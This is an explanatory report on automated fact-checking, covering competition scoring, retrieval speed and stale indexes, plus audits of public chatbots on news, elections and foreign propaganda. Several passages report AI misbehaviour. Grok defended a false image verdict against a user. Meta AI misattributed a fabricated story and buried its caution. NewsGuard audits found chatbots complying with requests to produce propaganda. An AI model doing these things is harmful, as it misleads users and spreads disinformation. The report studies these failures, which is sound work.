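One claim in the dataset is that the United States succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labelled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". If these count as three facts, a system that finds only one has a recall of 0.33 and gets no credit, even with the right verdict. A system that finds the 2007 and 2017 figures has a recall of 0.67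 and passes the evidence test, but it would probably answer "supported" because it missed the 2018 rise.

Under this measure, systems get no credit for good evidence that differs from the annotators'. People who rated 198 samples of the systems' evidence judged almost 80% mostly or very relevant to the claim, but found that 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. The winner's score of 33% therefore probably understates how often it reached a sound verdict.

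No system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" (about 42 in the test set) or "conflicting evidence" (about 17). The winner got credit for about four of the 42 and one of the 17, and four of the seven teams got none of the 42. Some teams never used these labels, which had little effect on their scores because 72% of the claims were refuted.

People judged the systems' evidence insufficient in 37 of the samples they rated, but the systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 26 of those. This is a serious weakness for urgent work, where "not enough evidence" is often the right answer.

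### Why 33% and 63% are not comparable

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the winner of the 2024 competition scored 63%. That competition used about 2,200 older claims and set no time limit. Teams could search the web live and use large commercial models such as GPT-4o. The store for some claims mistakenly contained later fact-checks.

The score also changed in 2025. In 2024, the organisers compared the system's evidence with the annotators' by matching words, and a claim needed a score of 0.25 to pass the evidence test. Word matching penalises evidence that uses different wording or different valid facts. For example, a source that ranks South Africa ninth in Africa for alcohol consumption shares few words with one that gives the average as 7.1 litres per person. The 2024 scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how well the evidence covered the annotators' evidence,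 while the 2025 measure had a correlation of 0.40.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), the paper on the winning system, lists both scores for most of the 2025 entries. The baseline had the highest score under the old method, 0.50, but only 0.20 under the new one. The winner's score fell from 0.41 to 0.33, while Yellow Flash's rose from 0.16 to 0.25, so scores from one method can't be converted to the other.

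Ullrich and Drchal also made a fairer comparison by changing only the model in their own pipeline and applying the new measure to the development claims, a smaller public set. GPT-4o scored 0.40 and Qwen3-14B, which fits on one GPU, scored 0.42. The fall from 63% to 33% is therefore not evidence that the hardware limit halved the quality of fact-checking.

### What the knowledge store does in advance

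To build the 2025 store, the organisers had ChatGPT write search queries based on each claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. It wrote some queries to find background or check whether the claim came from a satirical site. In others, it changed a name, date or event in the claim to bring in misleading pages. The organisers collected the first page of Google results for every query, kept pages dated before the claim, and added the pages the annotators had used.

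The result is an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, 593 of which yielded text. That text totals about 2.5 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), or roughly 19 novels of 100,000 words each.

Searching Google with the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims. The full set of queries found it for 19, but no system could write some of those queries for a new claim. With only 20 claims, the true rates could be about 12% to 54% for the claim alone and 75% to nearly 100% for the full set, though the gap is too large to be chance.

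This explains why the winner could search with only the claim and still come first. The organisers had already done the difficult part by working out what to look for and collecting the pages. A newsroom that receives a new claim has no such store, and it would often miss some of the evidence if it searched with the claim alone.

Live search can still compete when there is enough time. In 2024, the team Papelo searched Google instead of the store and came fifth of 21. Papelo also found that, for 297 of 500 claims, the store's software had failed to extract the text properly from at least one of the annotators' pages, even though the page's address was in the store.

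### A time budget for one claim

The time budget below compares a system that searches the web live with one that already has an index of the pages. The speeds are illustrative round numbers. Both systems run five searches at once, and the live system downloads 50 pages, ten at a time. Each page has 4,200 tokens, as in the 2025 store, and the system divides it into 500-token passages.

| Step | Assumed speed | Live search | Index built in advance |
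|---|---|---|---|
| Write five queries (100 tokens) | 25 tokens a second | 4 s | 4 s |
| Search | 1 second | 1 s | 1 s |
| Download 50 pages | 2 seconds a page | 10 s | 0 s |
| Re-rank 420 passages, or 40 from the index | 100 passages a second | 4.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Read the ten best (5,000 tokens) | 1,000 tokens a second | 5 s | 5 s |
| Write the reasons and verdict (500 tokens) | 25 tokens a second | 20 s | 20 s |
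| Total | | 44.2 s | 30.4 s |

One round of live searching fits into a minute, but a second round would repeat the first four steps. That would add 19 seconds and bring the total to about 63 seconds before the model reads the new passages.

At these speeds, downloading all 1,019 pages would take about three and a half minutes, and reading the whole store with the language model would take about 42 minutes. Any system with a one-minute limit must therefore leave most of the text unread. In both columns, the model spends more time writing than on any other step.

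### What each shortcut costs

The winning system split the pages into pieces of up to 2,048 characters and computed their embeddings in advance, which cut each search to less than a second. For each claim, it chose ten pieces that were similar to the claim but different from one another. It then gave the model these pieces with the text around them, up to 60,000 characters (about 15,000 tokens) in total, and asked for the questions, answers and verdict in a single reply. Ullrich and Drchal believe that reading so much text was the main reason they won.

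*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up's system, which did even more before timing began, indexing the documents and having a language model summarise them. This is possible only if somebody has already assembled the pages for the claim. A newsroom can index a general collection in advance, such as Wikipedia or its own archive, but it cannot summarise pages about a claim that nobody has made yet.

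Other systems saved time by handling less text. The baseline kept at most 5,000 sentences per claim for its word search and 500 for re-ranking. If each sentence has 25 tokens, an average store probably holds about 100,000 sentences, so a useful one that shares few words with the query can be lost. Single sentences also lose their context. The ten best sentences that Yoon and colleagues passed to the next stage covered 37% of the annotators' evidence, while the ten best whole documents covered 52%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the measure does not penalise extra text.

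Using a smaller model reduced accuracy only slightly. Yoon and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compressed to fit on the GPU, with an 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model labelled 69.2% of the development claims correctly and the smaller one 67.4%. Llama 3.1, an older 8-billion-parameter model, scored 58.8%, below the 61% it would have scored by answering "refuted" every time. In the winning system, GPT-4o did no better than Qwen3-14B, even though the prompt came from the team's 2024 system, which ran on GPT-4o.

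EFC, the fastest system, sometimes gave a verdict of "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" based only on the similarity scores of the retrieved passages, without having a language model read them. It scored zero on both kinds of claim.

### How many searches are worth the time

A system can also save time by searching only when it needs to. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model either answers at once, if it is confident, or writes a search query and then decides again. With GPT-4o mini, it checked 559 claims in 1.25 hours, about eight seconds each. Three other systems were about as accurate but took between 15 and 27 seconds per claim.

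On a separate set of 631 claims, requiring at least one search nearly doubled search costs, from $0.44 to $0.83, without improving F1. Requiring two searches lowered F1 slightly.

Searching took little of the time. When Xie and colleagues switched off the search tool, the 559 claims took 1.34 hours, slightly longer than with search. When they told the model not to write out its reasoning, the time fell to 0.54 hours, with mixed effects on accuracy. This fits the time budget above, in which writing is the slowest step.

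These results do not carry over well to breaking news. The claims Xie and colleagues tested come from language models' answers, mostly on general knowledge, and the system checked them nearly as well without searching. A model can be just as confident about a fact that has changed since its training, such as who holds an office, and would then skip a search it needed.

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, limited how often six language models could search while answering questions. On questions that require several documents, the models averaged 56% accuracy with one search, 71% with two, and 75% with either three or no limit. On simpler questions, GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from a second or third search.

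Better ranking can be a faster way to gain accuracy than more searching. Adding embedding search and a re-ranker to a plain word search raised accuracy on the harder questions by nine points on average. The re-ranker scored 100 passages per search, which would take one second in the time budget above, compared with 19 seconds for another round of live searching.

Those questions all had answers in the collection, unlike many claims. In fact-checking, more searching helps less consistently. Pavlíček and colleagues found no overall benefit. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, an agent modelled on FIRE asked for a second search on 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 48% of the claims right, against 38% for a single search, but on ClimateCheck it scored 56% against 60%. With the annotators' evidence, the same model scored 87% on AVeriTeC and 71% on ClimateCheck. The second search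 returned eight passages and the single search three, so the gain on AVeriTeC may come partly from reading more text.

If a quarter of claims need a second round, the average time in the budget rises only from 44 to 49 seconds. But those claims, probably the difficult ones, take over a minute each. A journalist waiting for one of those verdicts would notice the delay, even if the system met a limit on average time.

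### Live web search with a small model

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that searches Google while the user waits. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plans the queries, summarises each page and discards the useless ones. It then combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and gives a verdict. Checking a claim took 66 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 79 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A version with 32 billion parameters took 127 seconds and was no more accurate.

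ClaimCheck gave the right label for 76.4% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Always answering "refuted" would score 61%. The 76.4% can't be compared with the 33% in the competition, because Putta and colleagues did not require the evidence to match the annotators'. They excluded pages published after each claim, but such date filters are unreliable, so some later information may have got through.

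On 100 claims, this small model scored 75% when it wrote out its reasoning and 54% when it didn't, and the reasoning added only about five seconds per claim. The winning system in the competition gained almost nothing from written reasoning, so a designer who needs to save time has to test whether a particular system can do without it.

The public demonstration of ClaimCheck saves time by using only the top three results for each query. The 76.4% figure may not hold for that version, since the useful page is often ranked below those three.

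ClaimCheck's instructions are a bigger problem for urgent claims. They tell the model to answer "refuted" if no credible source supports a claim, and to use "not enough evidence" only as a last resort. This suits AVeriTeC, where only 7% of the development claims have that label. Applied to events from an hour ago, the same rule would make the model label true claims "refuted" because no one had reported them yet.

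Putta and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search. It took about one second per claim and labeled 74.6% of claims correctly, but it often retrieved the fact-check that contained the answer. Its speed shows how much time a large company can save by maintaining its own search index and fast hardware.

### Checking speech as people talk

V and Setty (2024), in *LiveFC*, describe a system that checks debates and speeches during the broadcast:

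1. It transcribes the audio and identifies the speaker.
2. A language model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, and a classifier selects those worth checking.
3. A language model turns each selected claim into questions, and the system searches several web search engines and an archive of 280,000 fact-checks.
4. A classifier compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the majority decides the verdict.

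LiveFC identified 691 claims in the first US presidential debate of 2024, which lasted about 90 minutes. That is roughly one claim every eight seconds. A machine checking one claim per minute would have needed eleven and a half hours. LiveFC uses small, compressed models for most steps and, according to V and Setty, produces verdicts within seconds.

PolitiFact checked 30 claims from the debate. LiveFC identified all of them, and its verdicts scored a macro F1 of 84 out of 100 against PolitiFact's. That is a good result, but the sample is small, and politicians often repeat claims about which evidence already exists. LiveFC also selected many unimportant statements, which V and Setty removed afterwards.

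The system had only two labels, "supported" and "disputed". It labeled 375 of the 691 claims "disputed", but some of these may only have lacked evidence. Three people rated the completeness of the evidence for 20 claims at an average of 3.5 out of 5. During a live broadcast, viewers have little time to notice that a "disputed" label is based on little evidence.

### Fast indexes and fresh pages

*FlashCheck* (Nanekhan et al., 2025) makes a copy of Wikipedia faster to search by keeping only sentences with a citation. This reduced the copy from 126.5 million sentences to 51.7 million and the time per claim from 831 to 419 milliseconds. Compressing the embeddings of the extracted facts shrank their index from 9.7 GB to about 0.7 GB. This helps on cheap hardware or with large numbers of claims, but saving about 0.4 seconds per claim matters little when the limit is a minute. The filtering also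 removes sentences whose only source is cited in a neighbouring sentence.

Nanekhan and colleagues used the system to check 281 claims from a 2024 US presidential debate against a Wikipedia copy from 1 January 2024. The debates took place in June and September, so the copy was at least five months old and contained nothing about events in between.

The more often an operator rebuilds an index, the more likely it is to include a recent text. If the operator rebuilds it every T days and a claim arrives at a random moment, the chance that the index includes a text published d days earlier is d/T, or 100% if d is at least T. For a text published three days before the claim, the chance is 10% with a monthly rebuild, 43% with a weekly one and 100% with a daily one.

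Live search also uses an index, which the search company keeps up to date, but downloading and ranking the pages takes about 14 seconds in the budget above. A system can also search its own index first and go to the web only if that fails. If it needs the web for 23% of claims, as one configuration of Kolli and colleagues' system did, the average time is 30.4 + 0.23 × 44.2, or about 41 seconds. Claims that need both searches take about 75 seconds.

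This combination makes up for missing pages but not outdated ones. With the 2017 copy of Wikipedia, for instance, the system would still find Theresa May listed as prime minister and would not search the web. A safer rule would send any claim about the present to live search, even if the index appears to settle it.

### When the evidence does not exist yet

For a new claim, the time to a well-founded verdict has three parts:

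time to verdict = wait for publication + delay before the knowledge base includes the text + computing time

Suppose a statistics office publishes the relevant figure three hours after a speech, and the knowledge base adds it ten hours after that. A system that takes 54 seconds to check a claim would give its verdict about 13 hours after the speech. A system that takes 7 seconds would save 47 seconds. Updating the knowledge base every hour would save at least nine hours.

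The AVeriTeC competitions can't measure this wait, because their annotators used only evidence dated before each claim. Professional fact-checkers can also use later evidence, and they often obtain it themselves. They consulted experts on 30% of the claims in the 2025 test set, and no search could have found an expert's reply before the journalist asked for it. The annotators still reached verdicts on these claims from older sources, so the experts' help was not always essential.

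A system with a deadline can give a provisional "not enough evidence" verdict and check the claim again as new texts appear. This works better for major news than for local claims, because the text that would settle a local claim may never be published.

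## Tests of chatbots that the public uses

Many people now check rumours by asking a chatbot. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, reported polling in 2026 in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to fact-check claims.

A chatbot with web search uses the open web as its knowledge base. The web is far broader than Wikipedia or a fact-check archive, and search engines pick up major news within minutes. The web also contains rumours, propaganda and pages that are years out of date. The chatbot's software determines whether to search, what to search for and which results to use.

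Outsiders who test a chatbot see its answer and usually some links, but not its searches or the pages it read but didn't use. When an answer is wrong, they can't tell whether the evidence wasn't online, the search missed it or the model misread it. The links are also unreliable. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

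### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. One of the five marking criteria was timeliness, which covered whether an answer reflected current information and whether the chatbot recognised that its knowledge might be out of date.

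In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one, and some presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This matters for subjects like voter ID, because voters need photo ID for council elections in England but not in Scotland or Wales.

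The web may have had the correct answer in both cases. Governments publish their rules, but last year's announcement usually stays online after the rule changes, and it matches the question as well as the new one does. A system that ranks pages by similarity won't reliably put the newer page first unless it also weighs the date.

Repeating the questions daily also showed that a chatbot could give different answers to the same question. Anyone who asks only once, as most users do, may get a good answer or a bad one. Seventy days of answers are good evidence of how stable each model is on these subjects, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

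### Before and after a fact-check appears

Full Fact's other study, published in August (Full Fact, 2026), comes closer to an experiment on the currency of reference texts. From February, its staff asked chatbots neutral questions about false claims and fake images that Full Fact was about to check, then asked again after publishing their own article. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and rifts in the royal family.

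Some models began giving correct answers within days, while others were still wrong after the fact-check was published. Publication should have fixed most of the errors if the lack of a fact-check had been the only cause. The errors that remained suggest that the software did not search, did not find the article or gave it too little weight.

The design resembles a natural experiment because the question and the model stay the same while the web gains a text that settles the claim. But newspapers may also publish their own corrections, companies update their models, and answers vary from day to day, as the 22-question study showed. A stronger version would also track, over the same days, similar false claims that nobody fact-checked. If the answers about those claims improved just as much, the improvement could not be credited to the fact-checks.

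Full Fact tested the models through the programming interfaces that companies offer to developers, where web search is often off unless the developer turns it on. A model without search can't learn of a new article until it is next trained. The 39 errors are a total rather than a rate, so they can't be compared with the percentages from other tests.

### Questions about the news

One of the largest international tests of chatbots on news predates both Full Fact studies. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists from these organisations judged over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

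About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major factual errors.

Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. Gemini raised the average, which was 34% for the other three. Its problems were mostly with attribution. It credited a source wrongly or named none in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. An answer with a wrong credit is hard to check but may still be true.

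Some of the factual errors came from old information. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May, which was probably among the most widely covered news online that month. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named Francis when testers asked who the Pope was. According to the blog Status-Q (2025), Copilot's reply also briefly mentioned that Francis was dead, so it evidently had the newer information and still gave the old answer.

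Another answer told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It was based on a BBC article almost 20 years old. The article was genuine and its publisher reliable, but it was out of date. A filter that checks only the publisher's reliability would have accepted it.

### Foreign propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got more encouraging results in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one like "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

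The reviewers counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed its premise or sources correctly somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. Roughly 135 of 180 answers, or about three-quarters, met this standard. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

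A chatbot's answer could contain a useful caution that a hurried reader might miss. Meta AI attributed a false story, that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, to the French magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had never published it; a video had impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

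The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also compared the chatbots and summaries with ordinary search results, this time counting only complete failures. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story. By this measure, the chatbots failed least often and the summaries most often.

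That comparison is lenient to both sides. A chatbot passes even if its caution appears far down in the answer, and a search engine passes if it returns a single good link, which the user may not open. Fifteen stories are also a small sample, and six chatbots' answers about the same story are not six independent results.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is a fair reason not to treat the results as everyday error rates. The objection matters less for fact-checking, because someone who has just seen a rumour may well ask this kind of question. The test is now hard to repeat because Microsoft responded by no longer producing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with it.

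### Voting rules

Official sites have definite answers to questions about how to vote, but a chatbot with web search can still answer incorrectly because American voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and change with each election. A search for one county's rules returns many pages that resemble the right one but don't answer the question. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that an answer for the wrong year or state can make a voter miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

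The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven products to questions that Google's autocomplete suggests, during the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter.

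Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming the sample had equal numbers of answers from all seven. All seven searched the same web, so differences this large must come from how the products search it, how they read it, or how often they rely on the model's memory instead.

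The products also refused, failed or gave no answer more often in Spanish (32% of the voting questions) than in English (14% of the same questions). Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. The voting rules are the same in both languages, but the web is a narrower knowledge base for Spanish speakers.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, also tested chatbots on election questions. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark model gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. The 2025 elections were on 4 November, so the model may have carried over the previous year's date.

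One remedy is to stop using the open web for such questions. Anchor Change reports that OpenAI planned to take voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This fits DeVerna and colleagues' finding that a curated archive helped almost every model, while web search helped only some.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Four of the tests have both a broad and a narrow count:

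| Test | Subject | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | News | 45% with any significant problem | 20% with major factual errors |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% with a factual error |
| ISD, September 2026 | Voting | 29% incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% that could seriously mislead |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated | 5.9% that could mislead a voter |

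*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the Forum AI figures, which come from a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. In every row the narrow count is less than half the broad one. Most of the gap between the two voting tests, at 29% and 13.9%, comes from incomplete answers. Without them, ISD's figure falls from 29% to 12%.

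Refusals can distort a comparison over time, because a chatbot that often declines to answer will repeat few false claims even if it has little reliable information. NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that repeated a false claim therefore rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase.

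NewsGuard's own audits also use harder questions than the test with NPR did. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits include not only neutral and leading questions but also requests from a user who is trying to produce propaganda. A chatbot that complies with such a request has a problem with its safeguards, which better evidence would not necessarily fix.

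The age of the claim probably matters most for currency. Full Fact first asked about each claim before its own fact-check existed, when there may have been little else to find. The propaganda test was run up to seven months after the stories appeared, and NewsGuard had written a report on each. The two results need not conflict, because chatbots can do badly on new claims and well on ones that have already been covered.

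### Data voids and the Pravda network

A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. When someone searches for it, whatever pages there are rank at the top of the results because there are no better ones. Data voids form around breaking news, obscure names and phrases newly coined in rumours. They resemble gaps in a knowledge base, but a web search may return the rumour itself, while a search of a saved copy of Wikipedia would return something irrelevant.

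In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a false rumour held that flight-tracking data showed Chinese planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the rumour first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Across all of NewsGuard's questions that month, the chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time. The sources behind the error included *The Telegraph*, which had run a story about mysterious Chinese transport planes, so a model that counted reputable outlets would have found support for the rumour.

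Propagandists can also fill a void on purpose. According to NewsGuard, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims, and so got those claims into AI models. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, far more than human readers could use, which is the main reason to suspect that the articles are meant for software.

Researchers disagree about whether such flooding works on chatbots generally or mostly on topics with few reliable sources. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found support for the second view: AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The test by NPR and NewsGuard also supports this view. The AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary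 search engines listed them, so the pages seem to reach chatbots largely through normal search.

This does not rule out an effect through training. A false claim that appears thousands of times in a model's training data can turn up in its answers without a link to any propaganda site, so a count of citations would miss it. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, or there may have been little else to cite on those stories.

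If flooding works through training, models should repeat the network's claims even with web search switched off, and even on subjects with plenty of good coverage. If voids are the cause, errors should cluster on subjects with little coverage and fade once a reliable page appears. Blocking the network's sites would help against flooding, but it would leave a void that the next rumour could fill. Wack and others have found that fact-checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

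Searching in several languages can fill some gaps in the reference texts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found the debunkings and summarised them in English. But a study in *Nature* found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extends to other countries with little media freedom. Where a state controls most of what people publish in a language, the texts can be plentiful and recent but still one-sided.

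### Grok and Community Notes during breaking news

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies quickly and publicly, while the rumour is spreading. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, studied this use of Grok during the first three days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. It analysed about 130,000 posts, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*.

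DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok struggled to verify facts that others had already confirmed, recognise fake images and avoid unsupported claims. It also lists Grok's earlier mistakes about the India-Pakistan conflict and the Los Angeles protests. The study dates from mid-2025, and later versions do better in some tests. Grok 4.3 scored highest of the models in CommunityFact, although it was searching a web that already contained the corrections.

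Mistakes about images have continued. In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and someone posted a video of it on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how Grok told users that the video showed a blaze in Tel Aviv and called a real photograph of the fire AI-made. Grok may have taken the false caption as evidence because it was the text closest to the video. News reports on the Glasgow fire would have contradicted the caption only if Grok had matched the building in the video to the one in the reports.

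Grok made the opposite error after a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon in England. It called an AI-generated picture of an injured man genuine and defended this verdict when a user questioned it, though it later conceded the point to another user. The Independent lists three clues that AI had made the picture: garbled lettering on the uniforms, the wrong type of seats, and apparent confirmation from an account that had posted it. A larger collection of texts would not have supplied the first two clues, which are in the picture itself.

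Community Notes work more slowly. As on Meta's platforms, a note on X needs enough helpful ratings before it appears. This commonly takes hours and sometimes days, and most proposed notes never appear. In July 2025 X began a pilot that also lets AI programs write notes. They can draft a note within minutes, but people still have to rate it like any other. The pilot therefore speeds up drafting, which already took less time than rating, though having more drafts might make a good one available sooner.

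Grok and Community Notes also depend on each other. NPR (2025) reports that DFRLab researchers found that Grok refers to Community Notes when users ask it to check something. There is usually no note in the first hours of a rumour, so Grok has the least evidence when its speed advantage over the notes is greatest. Having AI programs write some of the notes adds another risk. If a program drafts a note from the same weak pages that Grok would have found, and raters approve it, Grok could then cite the note as independent confirmation.
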